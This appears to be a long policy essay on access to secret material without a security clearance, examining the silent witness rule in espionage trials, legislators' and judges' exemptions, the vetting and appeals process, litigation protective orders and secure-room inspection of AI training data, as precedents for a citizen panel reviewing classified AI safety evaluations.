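The jury convicted Mallory on all four counts. The judge set aside two because prosecutors had not shown that they belonged in a Virginia court, but still sentenced him to 20 years in prison. On appeal, Mallory did not contest the use of the rule for classified documents. He argued that no court had applied it to public ones before, and the appeals court ruled against him. The leading precedent therefore upholds an unusual extension of the rule but leaves open whether its ordinary use is lawful.

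It is hard to say how often jurors see evidence this way. A former CIA lawyer told Parloff that people inside the agency regard the rule as "a totally common thing", but few published decisions discuss it. In both Rosen and Mallory, Ellis sealed the orders that approved specific uses of the rule, so a trial can use it and leave little public record. Espionage charges still go to juries. A San Diego jury convicted the Navy sailor Jinchao Wei in August 2025 after a five-day trial, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*.

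Parloff expected the Florida prosecution of Donald Trump for keeping classified documents to strain the rule. The indictment listed 31 documents, 21 of them top secret. He thought that unless prosecutors declassified or found substitutes for many of them, the trial would look more like the plan Ellis had refused than the one Ellis had approved. Mallory also did not bind the Florida judge, because her court belongs to a different circuit. The case never went to trial, so the rule was not tested on that much evidence.

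### Is a trial public if the public can't follow it?

A defendant has a constitutional right to a public trial, and the public has its own right to watch. Both rights exist partly to keep judges, prosecutors and witnesses honest. The obvious objection to the silent witness rule is that the public cannot check a verdict that rests on evidence it has not seen.

Prosecutors in Rosen first argued that the trial would be open because the public would be in the room. They had apparently dropped this argument by the time Ellis ruled, and he thought they were right to, because it would make a trial "open" even if nobody watching could understand it. In his view, the rule always closes part of a trial, so the government has to pass the strict test every time it wants to use the rule.

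The government revived the argument in Mallory, and the appeals court was more receptive. Niemeyer doubted that there had been a closure, because no one had to leave. Spectators heard repeatedly that the defence exhibits were public government documents about the method in the White Paper, and they could see that the court was hearing Mallory's defence. If it was a closure, it was a partial one, for which several other appeals courts require only a substantial reason. The court didn't have to choose between that standard and the strict test. Ellis had applied the strict test before trial, and the appeals judges found that his reasons for protecting the classified papers also covered the public documents that would have revealed what was in them.

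The two judges disagree less than this suggests. Niemeyer accepted that the rule could seriously interfere with the public's understanding in another case, and Ellis accepted that using it for a few minutes could be justified. They disagree about what the government must prove to use it briefly. Mallory gives little support to prosecutors who want to conduct a trial largely in code, because the court repeatedly emphasized how limited the use had been.

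Ellis also found it hard to believe that secrets the government was willing to show to jurors, alternates and uncleared witnesses needed such rigorous protection from everyone else. He used this point against a blanket claim of secrecy, as a reason to demand evidence about each item. It works well for that purpose but seems too strong as a general argument. Telling a dozen people who are under a judge's instructions is much less risky than telling the world, and a government can reasonably accept one and resist the other. An AI company that offered to show a panel its test results but insisted that publication would be catastrophic could expect the same demand for evidence about each item.

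### Arguing a case in code

The most damaging objection to the first Rosen plan was that lawyers cannot argue properly about something they cannot mention. Suppose that, in the radar case, a magazine had already reported that the station misses aircraft below 350 metres. The defence wants to convince jurors that the difference between 300 and 350 is trivial and that the secret was effectively public. The lawyer can ask aloud only whether the figure in line 9 is close to the figure in the article. If the expert replies that it is not close enough, the lawyer needs to say both numbers to press the point.

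Ellis argued that a lawyer could not seriously test whether disclosing a fact would harm the country while having to call it "the fact on page 10". Defendants who chose to testify would, in his view, have the most difficulty, because they would need to explain what they had heard, from whom, and why they thought it was public, all in page references and code letters. Jurors would have to decode each answer quickly enough to keep up with the next question. He also worried that jurors would infer from the procedure itself that the information was a closely held secret.

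In the second ruling, Ellis allowed the rule to be used only sparingly and judged each use by its effect on the defence. A judge has to consider whether an ordinary juror could follow the evidence, whether the lawyers could still cross-examine and argue about it, and whether an instruction to the jury would cure any prejudice. Ellis admitted that this is harder than checking a summary against its original, where the judge only has to decide whether a missing fact matters.

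Mallory made similar complaints, and Niemeyer replied that the rule had not kept any of his evidence from the jury. Jurors had the public documents and could see that the government had written openly about the same method. Mallory also argued that forbidding lawyers to say certain words led jurors to think those words were important. The court answered that jurors had been told repeatedly that the exhibits were public.

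The second answer works for public exhibits but not for classified ones. A judge cannot tell jurors that a top secret memo is public, so they may still assume it must be dangerous. The first answer does not address Ellis's 2007 concern that jurors can have a document in their hands and still miss the argument about it. Jurors can probably manage half an hour of reading along with an expert, but neither court had evidence from jurors about how well they followed.

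Codes are not fully secure either. The Rosen hearings showed that a witness who said "Country A" in one answer might then be asked about his job and reveal that it concerned a particular country. Ellis saw no way to make witnesses speak in code throughout their testimony. In Mallory, the same risk led him to extend the rule from secret documents to public ones.

A citizen panel could avoid most of this by discussing secret material in private sessions. Members could then ask an engineer what a test had found and get an answer in plain words, which jurors in a silent witness trial cannot. But outsiders would see even less than the gallery saw in Mallory, where reporters at least heard the questions.

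## Access that comes with an office: legislators and judges

Members of the US Congress and federal judges with life tenure may read classified documents without a security clearance. The justification is that their access comes with their constitutional role. Congress oversees the agencies that hold the secrets, sets their budgets and writes the laws they work under, and it cannot do this properly without seeing some of what they do. Those agencies belong to the executive branch, which also decides who gets a clearance, so if members of Congress needed clearances, the executive branch could choose who oversees it.

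Suppose a senator has spent two years asking an intelligence agency about a failed programme. If senators needed security clearances, an official could find an old debt in her file and suspend her access the week before a hearing. The official might sincerely believe the debt made her a risk, but other senators would struggle to tell whether the suspension was retaliation.

### Proposals to vet legislators

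Members of Congress have never needed security clearances, according to *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Kaiser 2011), a briefing for legislators. Most proposals to require them date from the late 1980s, when Congress and the executive were accusing each other of leaks. A 2006 bill would have required clearances for members of the House intelligence committee and of the subcommittee that funds defence, but it did not specify who would investigate the members or who would decide whether they passed.

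Supporters of vetting legislators argue that it would keep untrustworthy members away from secrets and make the rest more careful. It might also persuade agencies to share more. Opponents reply that an executive agency would compromise the legislature's independence if it investigated members, saw their files or decided whether to clear them.

Congress could avoid that by doing the vetting itself. Kaiser mentions Congress's own security offices and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, as possible investigators, and says party leaders or a special panel of members might decide each case. Other objections would remain, because an inexperienced adjudicator might get a case wrong, unproven allegations might reach prosecutors, and Congress would be divided into members with clearance and members without it.

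The argument that the executive should not choose its own overseers is therefore strong against vetting by the executive but weak against vetting by someone independent. It also does not explain why the President, who runs the executive, needs no clearance. A better explanation is that voters have already decided who should hold the office, and a security official should not be able to undo part of their decision. This reasoning also applies to legislators, but not to federal judges, who are not elected.

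### How Congress restricts its own members

Members of Congress are exempt from vetting, but in practice what they can see depends largely on their committee assignments, which party leaders control, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023). Members of the House must also swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

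Committees set further limits. A House member who does not sit on the intelligence committee has to ask its chair for access, and the chair consults the senior member of the other party. The committee may refuse, offer a briefing, or show some or all of the documents, and it can forbid note-taking. The House Armed Services Committee's rules, by contrast, are meant to ensure access for any House member who asks.

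For the most sensitive covert operations, the law sometimes allows the executive to report only to the "Gang of Eight" instead of the full intelligence committees. The eight are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. They could not share what they heard with other committee members until Congress loosened the procedure in its intelligence legislation for 2010.

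Staff do need clearances. A House member may have no more than two cleared aides, and neither may see compartmented information, so a member can read a report that nobody in their office may discuss with them. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, published by POGO, a group that campaigns on government oversight, argues that this weakens Congress because members rely on staff to sift large amounts of material. The lack of help would be a bigger problem for a citizen panel, whose members would start out knowing less about the subject than a legislator who has sat on a committee for ten years.

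### Judges, magistrates and clerks

Only federal judges with life tenure are exempt from the clearance requirement. Magistrate judges, who serve fixed terms and handle much of the courts' preliminary work, need a clearance, as law clerks do. Reagan notes that magistrate judges get theirs more easily because they already had a background check when they were appointed.

Investigating court staff gives the executive some influence over whom a judge can consult. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Smith* that these investigations do not violate the separation of powers. The courts have in effect protected decision-makers from vetting while accepting it for their staff.

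The President also chooses life-tenured judges, with the Senate's consent. They are independent because the President cannot then remove them for an unwelcome ruling, whereas an agency can review a clearance at any time.

Even judges are not always entitled to see secret evidence. The Supreme Court has held that a judge should not insist on reading, even alone, a document that the government claims is a state secret if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger to national security.

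### Britain, Canada and Norway

Other democracies have divided the same powers differently. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has nine members from the two houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The Act does not require members to hold a security clearance, but nobody can join without the Prime Minister's nomination, and ministers can withhold some sensitive information from the committee. The government does not fully control the members, who in 2020 elected Julian Lewis as chair over Chris Grayling, the government's preferred candidate.

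Canada gave the executive more control when it set up its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians in 2017. The Prime Minister recommends the members, and each must swear secrecy and obtain and keep a top secret clearance. Members cannot rely on parliamentary immunity if prosecuted for a leak. Some politicians think access is not worth such restrictions. In 2024 the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, declined to seek a clearance to read secret findings about foreign interference, arguing that it would restrict what he could say about it.

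Norway's Security Act of 2018 exempts members of parliament, ministers and Supreme Court judges from its chapter on vetting people (Lovdata, *Lov om nasjonal sikkerhet (sikkerhetsloven)*, 2018, text as of September 2019). The rest of the Act binds parliament only as far as parliament decides. Other statutes set special clearance rules for lower-court judges, so Norway's exemption starts at a higher level of the judiciary than the one in the United States.

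Canada's arrangement is the most open to the objection that those being overseen choose their overseers, because the government picks the members and controls their clearances. Its defenders can reply that agencies will tell a cleared committee more. Norway's exemption covers ministers as well as the legislators who oversee them, which suggests that access comes with high office in general rather than with oversight alone.

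### When legislators have leaked

The best-known disclosures by American legislators were deliberate, and the members who made them usually claimed that the public ought to know what they revealed. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a top secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. The next year the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members in their legislative work, shielded him from questioning about his conduct at the meeting.

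Penalties in later cases were modest. The House Armed Services Committee voted in 1975 to bar Representative Michael Harrington from its secret files after he passed on testimony about CIA operations in Chile. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unreleased but unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. The House had recently extended its secrecy oath to all members, and its ethics committee found the rule ambiguous and did not punish him.

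These cases are known because the member acted openly or later admitted it. A legislator who talks anonymously to a reporter may never be found, so the cases cannot show how often legislators leak. They do show that Congress has formal sanctions but has been reluctant to use severe ones. Each chamber can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, but none of these four lost a seat for the disclosure.

Vetting does not prevent leaks either. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a government contractor with a top secret clearance and charged him with passing classified information to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The charge is unproven, and one case cannot show whether cleared people leak less often than legislators.

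### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a preliminary assessment of the damage. Officials posted it late on a Monday to CAPNET, a system for sharing classified material with Congress, and CNN and the New York Times reported parts of it the next day. Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) reported that the White House then planned to post less on CAPNET. An administration source told Axios that material leaked almost as soon as it was posted there.

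The timing is suggestive, but people in the executive branch had the assessment too. ABC News (2025) reported that the administration had not publicly alleged that CAPNET was the source. House Speaker Mike Johnson still blamed Democrats, according to Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025). The House intelligence committee's Republican chair and its senior Democrat wrote to the Attorney General and the FBI director that they knew of no evidence about who was responsible (Crawford and Himes, 2025). They asked for an investigation, promised to review their committee's own controls, and said they expected the agencies to keep sharing intelligence as the law requires.

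The argument came up again in January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The executive has long told eight top lawmakers about such operations in advance, a practice supported by federal law, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Jacobson, 2026). This time it briefed some leaders only after the operation had begun. President Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026). Johnson gave reporters a different reason, saying that even assembling the eight during the December holiday would have set off alerts, according to Deseret News. His point would apply even to a group that never leaked, because people can notice a meeting without learning what was said at it.

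After both operations, lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and adds that her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed some briefings. The written rules changed much less than the practice, and the House oath still has the wording Kaiser recorded in 2011. The executive did not need to revoke anyone's clearance because it could stop sending reports, which also cut off members whom nobody suspected.

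A complaint about Gabbard herself shows the same power. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted for political reasons, and that an agency lawyer had failed to report a possible crime. Federal law permits employees to send such a complaint to the intelligence committees, as this one wanted to do, but the employee first needed guidance from Gabbard's office on how to transmit it securely. Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the inspector general asked for that guidance at least monthly from June. The Gang of Eight did not see the complaint until February 2026, a day after the Wall Street Journal revealed that it existed.

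The delay does not prove a cover-up. Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reported that inspectors general found the claim about political restriction not credible and that Gabbard denied wrongdoing. Her general counsel had cited the complexity of the classification as a reason for the delay. Even so, the office that was the subject of the complaint controlled how the complaint reached its overseers. The administration later invoked executive privilege to withhold the underlying intelligence even from the Gang of Eight, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הדיווח החשוד על קושנר ואיראן*, an Israeli news report.

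### Does a panel member hold an office?

The argument against vetting is in one respect stronger for a citizen panel than for a legislature. Organisers choose the panel's members by lottery so that nobody hand-picks them, and an agency that removed some through vetting would be hand-picking the panel. The objection is strongest if the panel is reviewing the government's own use of AI. If it is reviewing a company's safety case, government vetting is less troubling because the company is under scrutiny, unless the government has funded, bought or approved the model.

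The comparison with legislators is strained on accountability. Legislators serve for years and want to be re-elected and keep their committee seats, and their colleagues can expel them. Panel members are drawn to serve once, so they have no position to lose after the last session. This difference matters, but the mild sanctions legislators have faced suggest that it is smaller than it looks. Panel members would also lack the protection that the Speech or Debate Clause gave Gravel, so a member who copied him by reading a classified AI evaluation aloud at a public meeting could face prosecution.

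Supporters of panels can point out that jurors, like panel members, have no long-term position to lose. A juror is summoned by law, takes an oath, exercises public power for a few days or weeks and returns to private life. On this view, jury service is a temporary public office, and the federal courts give jurors access by virtue of that office when they decide not to require clearances. The argument about overseers does not require the office to be long or elected, since life-tenured judges are not elected.

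The reply works for jurors because the Constitution and federal statutes create their role, and because a judge supervises what they see. A group that an AI company or a minister invites to give advice has no comparable standing. A legislature could provide much of that standing by passing a statute that set the panel's question, required an oath, and fixed the penalty for a leak. The statute would also have to give someone the power to enforce the panel's access. Congress can subpoena an agency and cut its budget, yet congressional leaders still waited about eight months to read one complaint.

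## Security clearance for people outside government

Jurors, legislators and life-tenured judges can see the US government's secrets without a security clearance, but almost everyone else needs one. The argument for vetting people before they see secrets is that punishment comes too late to undo the harm from some leaks. If a leak exposes an informant inside a foreign army, jailing the leaker does not save the informant. Punishment also deters only people who expect to be caught, and someone who quietly passes a secret to a foreign intelligence service may never be caught.

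Jurors seem to be an exception to the clearance requirement, but prosecutors can drop a charge if the evidence is too dangerous to show a jury. The government might not have that safeguard with a citizen panel. If officials had promised the panel every relevant evaluation of an AI model, they could not withhold one without breaking the promise, so they would have more reason to vet the panelists.

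The argument depends on investigators being able to tell who will leak. They sometimes fail, as with Kevin Mallory, who had held a clearance as an intelligence officer. Nobody can count the leaks that vetting has prevented, because the people who failed it never saw the secrets.

### Sponsorship, questionnaire and investigation

People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work for one, has to sponsor them, so an AI company with no classified contract could not sponsor the members of a citizen panel. Executive Order 12968, which set the basic rules in 1995, generally restricts clearances to American citizens, though agencies can give limited access to foreigners whose special skills they need. The order covers "employees", which it defines to include anyone who acts on an agency's behalf, if the head of the agency agrees. An agency that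 convened a citizen panel could probably sponsor its members under that definition.

Applicants then fill in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. It covers their past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, police record and some aspects of their mental health. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years, and lying is a crime. A simpler form is replacing it, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's report on vetting reform, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Investigators sent back 2.9 percent of submissions that quarter for faults such as missing fingerprints, which took an average of 12.5 days to correct. Panel members might make more such mistakes than contractors, who have a company security officer to help them.

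The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. For a secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on police, credit and employment records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

### The guidelines and the whole-person test

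An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the applicant is eligible. Since 2017, agencies have used the same 13 guidelines, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement and substance misuse, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it.

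The adjudicator does not add up a score. Under the whole-person test, the official considers the applicant's life as a whole, good and bad, and asks nine things about any worrying conduct:

- how serious it was;
- the circumstances, including whether the applicant knew what they were doing;
- how recent and how frequent it was;
- how old and mature the applicant was;
- whether they took part voluntarily;
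- whether they have since changed;
- why they did it;
- whether someone could use it to pressure them;
- how likely it is to happen again.

Suppose a school cook owes $30,000 after a divorce. If she listed the debt on the form and has kept up a repayment plan for two years, the adjudicator may well clear her. If she ran up the same debt gambling and left it off the form, that raises concerns under both the financial and the personal conduct guidelines. Adjudicators have room for judgment, but the directive tells them to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can fail without anyone finding that she is likely to leak.

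Financial problems, usually unpaid debts or taxes, are the most common issue in the published decisions on contractors. Dishonesty on the form, drug use and close ties to people abroad also come up often. Apart from dishonesty, these are weak direct evidence of whether someone can keep a secret. Debt matters mainly because a foreign intelligence service could offer to pay it. That risk is more plausible for an engineer with years of access than for someone who reads one file.

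### Early access, appeals and life after clearance

Agencies can let some people start work before their investigation is finished, after a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few especially informative checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start this way, though only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. To read secrets before the final decision, an applicant needs an interim clearance, which agencies grant on similarly partial evidence and can withdraw at any time. The government is therefore willing to take some risk on people it has only partly checked, at least when it needs them at work.

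A contractor facing refusal of a clearance receives a statement of reasons, which lists the government's concerns. The applicant can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and can take a refusal to an appeal board. The office's lawyers check these statements before applicants receive them. Its director told an advisory committee in March 2026 that the lawyers had reviewed 1,024 statements over the past year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). These rejections suggest that without such a check, some applicants would be refused because of mistakes.

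People granted a clearance sign a secrecy agreement, Standard Form 312, before they see anything classified. Its obligations last for life unless the government releases the signer, so a panel member who spent one weekend with a classified file would still be bound decades later. A breach can lead to prosecution or a civil suit.

The government also keeps checking people while they hold a clearance. It used to reinvestigate them every few years, but under continuous vetting, automated searches of records now alert officials to events such as an arrest. The main investigating agency stopped offering routine reinvestigations in June 2026. Alerts can take a long time to resolve. Contractors complained in September, ExecutiveGov reported, that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. A similar delay could outlast a citizen panel, so its organisers would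 need to decide beforehand whether a member with an unresolved alert could keep reading classified material.

### Time, price and refusals

Waiting times depend on which applicants and which stages officials count.

| What officials measured | Cases counted | Top secret or high-risk posts | Secret or moderate-risk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, whole process, reported September 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
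| National security posts across government, whole process, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| Investigation alone, April to June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| Preliminary determination, April to June 2026 | Agencies that reported | 24 days | 11 days |

The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs, a trade publication that reported what the investigating agency told the advisory committee. The other figures come from the Performance Accountability Council. Contractors are probably the better guide for a citizen panel, because the government-wide average includes many military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). Of the contractors' 243 days for top secret, the investigation took 97 and the decision afterwards took 126. One reason the decision took so long is that the agency worked through a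 backlog of investigations and sent a wave of finished cases to its adjudicators.

Until this year, officials usually reported only the fastest 90 percent of cases. For the investigation alone, high-risk cases in the spring quarter averaged 67 days by that method and 82 days with every case included. The council's supplement gives 60 days by the old method for what appears to be the same quarter. GAO examined data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and judged 86 percent of the timeliness figures it analysed inaccurate. It concluded that much of the data given to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 had understated the wait. The agencies say they have since corrected the main error in their calculations.

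Applicants pay nothing for a clearance. The sponsoring agency usually pays for the investigation, which in recent years has cost several thousand dollars for top secret and a few hundred for secret. At those prices, the main obstacle to clearing a panel of fifty would be the wait rather than the money, because organizers would have to choose members most of a year ahead for a panel that meets for a few days.

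The hearings office's director told the committee that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The rate for first-time applicants may be lower, since people facing reinvestigation have already passed once. Sponsors also rarely put forward someone they expect to fail, and people with a conviction or heavy debts may never apply for such jobs. A lottery would pick some of those people, so those it selects could be refused more often. One participant in the March meeting asked whether the investigating agency would start publishing rejection rates for contractors, and the Information Security Oversight Office recorded the question as still unanswered.

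### Lawyers, historians and election officials

The government has cleared people without security careers for a single task, most commonly defence lawyers. The neutral Justice Department specialist who looks after the classified exhibits also helps the lawyers apply, so the department prosecuting their client is involved in their clearance. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government may also investigate the trustworthiness of people working for the defence and tell the judge what it finds. If a lawyer cannot get a clearance, the court can appoint another who already has one.

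Officials can grant clearances quickly when a trial depends on it. In Donald Trump's Florida case, prosecutors told the judge in 2023 that his lawyers could have interim clearances within days of submitting their forms, and final ones some weeks later. Cleared lawyers can read the classified evidence the government hands over in their case, though they may have to keep it from their client.

The Assassination Records Review Board is a closer precedent for a citizen panel, because its members decided what should happen to the secrets they read. Congress created it in 1992 to release government files on the killing of President Kennedy. The law required five private citizens with no federal job and no role in earlier investigations. President Clinton chose three historians, an archivist and a lawyer. In effect the White House sponsored them, and Congress told agencies to speed up their clearances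 without lowering the standard. They had to qualify for clearance before a Senate committee would consider them. They took office in April 1994, about a year and a half after the law passed, though a change of president and the search for nominees took up much of that time.

The members then read the full text of files that the CIA, the FBI and other agencies had withheld in whole or in part. They voted on more than 27,000 documents before the board closed in 1998. If an agency objected to releasing one of its files, only the President could overrule the board. This is good evidence that outsiders can pass the normal vetting and still rule against the agencies whose secrets they read. It is weaker evidence about people chosen at random, because the law required members of high professional standing and professional associations suggested candidates. The evidence is also limited because most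 of the secrets were about thirty years old.

State election officials needed clearances to see current intelligence. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the Department of Homeland Security offered to sponsor each state's chief election official and a couple of their staff, generally for secret clearances. The process was slow, and in March 2018 the department's secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, told senators that only about 20 of some 150 officials had full clearances. That February, the department had used a quicker method, a "one-day read-in", which let election officials hear a classified briefing on threats to their systems by giving them access for that occasion without a completed investigation.

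The read-in shows that the executive will shorten its own procedure when it wants outsiders to know something. But the officials were there to hear a warning the government had chosen to give them. They were not judging the government's work and could not demand other files. Outsiders have had little say over such arrangements lately. The committee that advises on sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private bodies had nine vacant non-federal seats in July 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (2026).

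### If the executive can refuse anyone

In all three cases, the executive decided who was fit to read its secrets. Courts rarely interfere with such decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a refusal. Lower courts have mostly followed *Egan*. They have left some room for claims that an agency broke its own rules or violated the Constitution, but they disagree about how much.

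In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of a group of people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers. In December a federal judge blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance, ruling preliminarily that the government could not summarily revoke a lawyer's clearance to penalise him for his clients. Agencies could still review his clearance in the ordinary way. A panel member removed after an ordinary review would find it much harder to prove a hidden motive, and the panel would probably finish its work before a court decided the case.

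One option is to let an independent adjudicator decide who gets clearance. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals is a partial model. It describes itself as independent and can reject the government's reasons for denying clearance, but it reports to the Department of War's general counsel, and the department's secretary appoints its judges. That may be enough for a contractor seeking a job, but it would be less reassuring to a panel judging whether the department's own AI system was safe. A judge or an officer appointed by the legislature would be more independent of the department, but would need the power to see the investigators' evidence and to order access. If the adjudicator couldn't order access, an agency could accept that a panel member was trustworthy and still refuse the file because the member had no need to know.

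Another reply is to lower the standard but limit what the person can see. A full clearance makes someone eligible for any secret at that level, subject to need to know, and often for years. A panel member might need to read only one file, in a guarded room, without a phone and without taking notes home. For that, an identity check, fingerprints and a search for foreign intelligence ties might be enough, and the times for preliminary determinations suggest that officials could complete these checks in weeks. The read-ins for election officials are a precedent for this approach, though not for letting outsiders read at length.

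A reading room prevents people from copying secrets but not from remembering them, so the lower standard is better suited to secrets that are hard to remember. A reader can remember an informant's name but is much less likely to remember the exact sequence of forty commands an AI model used to break into a test network. They could still tell someone that the attack worked.

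## Lawyers and experts who see what their clients may not

Commercial courts give much narrower access to secrets than a security clearance does. They let a few outside lawyers and experts read one company's files for one lawsuit. These people can't share what they read with the public or, for the most sensitive files, with their own client. They work under a court order and a judge can punish them for breaking it, but no government agency investigates them.

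According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, such an order has to give litigators the information that bears on the case, such as product designs and strategic plans, while keeping it from the public and from the people who make business decisions at a rival company. The order can do both because the person who examines the secret need not be someone who could profit from it. An engineer who has read a competitor's source code can't forget it when she next designs a product, however honest she is, so her company's outside lawyer, who doesn't design products, can examine it instead.

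### Three levels of secrecy

The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is a model that companies can adapt to their own disputes. It sorts documents into tiers, the last of which is optional.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Who on the other side may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information that the federal rules allow a court to protect | Outside lawyers, experts, and any staff who need it for the case |
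| Attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive information whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm | Outside lawyers, approved experts and, if the parties agree, in-house lawyers with no part in competitive decisions |
| Source code | Computer code, and formulas or specifications that describe it in detail | Outside lawyers and approved experts |

The company that produces a document chooses its tier. The model order forbids it to mark documents in bulk, and the other side can challenge any marking. If talks between the two sides fail, the company has at most 21 days from the challenge to ask the judge to keep the marking, and it has to persuade the judge that the marking is right. If it doesn't ask in time, it loses the marking. Courts have no such power to remove classification markings.

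### Reading source code in a locked room

Suppose a small company claims that a large one copied its software, and wants an expert to compare the two programs. Under the model order she would get to the code as follows:

1. The small company sends the large one her name, CV and current employer, with a list of everyone who has paid for her work in the field and every case in which she has testified over the past five years.
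2. The large company has 14 days to object in writing. If the two sides cannot settle the objection, the small company can ask the judge for permission, and the large company must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need.
3. Once approved, she reads the code on a secured computer in a secured room, usually at the office of the large company's lawyers. The computer has no connection to the internet or to any other machine, and she may not copy code onto a device. The other side may watch her, but only to check that she isn't recording or copying.
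4. She can ask for paper copies of limited portions that she needs for a court filing, an expert report or the trial. She may not print code simply because paper is easier to read.
5. Her side records the name of everyone who has inspected the code, locks up the printed pages and may not scan them.
6. Within 60 days of the end of the case, her side returns or destroys the material and certifies that it has done so, though the lawyers may keep an archive of filings and working papers.

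An optional clause also bars anyone who has read the most sensitive material from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. Otherwise, an expert could draft a patent to cover a rival's unreleased design without telling anyone what she had seen.

Litigants contest these details. In a 2013 patent case against Apple, the court kept the model order's rule that the side requesting printed pages must justify a disputed request. It also refused to let the plaintiff make electronic copies, according to *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm K&L Gates.

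### Inspecting the data behind ChatGPT

Copyright owners who sue AI developers have to find out whether a model was trained on their work. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for the writers Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay inspect its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI had never before shown the data to an outside party, according to the technology site Futurism. A magistrate judge adopted the agreed terms, which required a computer isolated from the internet and other networks (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024). In the New York Times's suit in New York, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code under similar conditions (the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025).

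Microsoft, which the Times also sued, agreed to a more detailed protocol for inspecting data used to post-train OpenAI's models, meaning to adjust them after their main training. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) requires inspectors to give their names at least five business days before their first visit, show photo identification, sign a log each day and leave their phones outside. Unlike the model order, it also has rules on notes. Inspectors may write down file names, the number of hits or a match score, but may not copy the data or encrypt their notes. If they ask to take an extract away, Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object.

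Nobody can read a training dataset in full. The protocol therefore lets inspectors ask to have their own search software installed on the computer, and requires Microsoft to make a reasonable effort to let programs run day and night. Much of the evidence about an AI model's safety would also have to be examined by running programs. For example, someone checking a claim that a model refuses dangerous requests would probably learn more by sending it a thousand new requests than by reading the developer's log of old ones.

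Inspectors also depend on equipment that the other side controls. OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, for searching its training data. The newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours on the search during November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the search data stored on one machine, Austin (2024) reports. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* says that OpenAI recovered much of the data, but the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. Both accounts call the deletion accidental.

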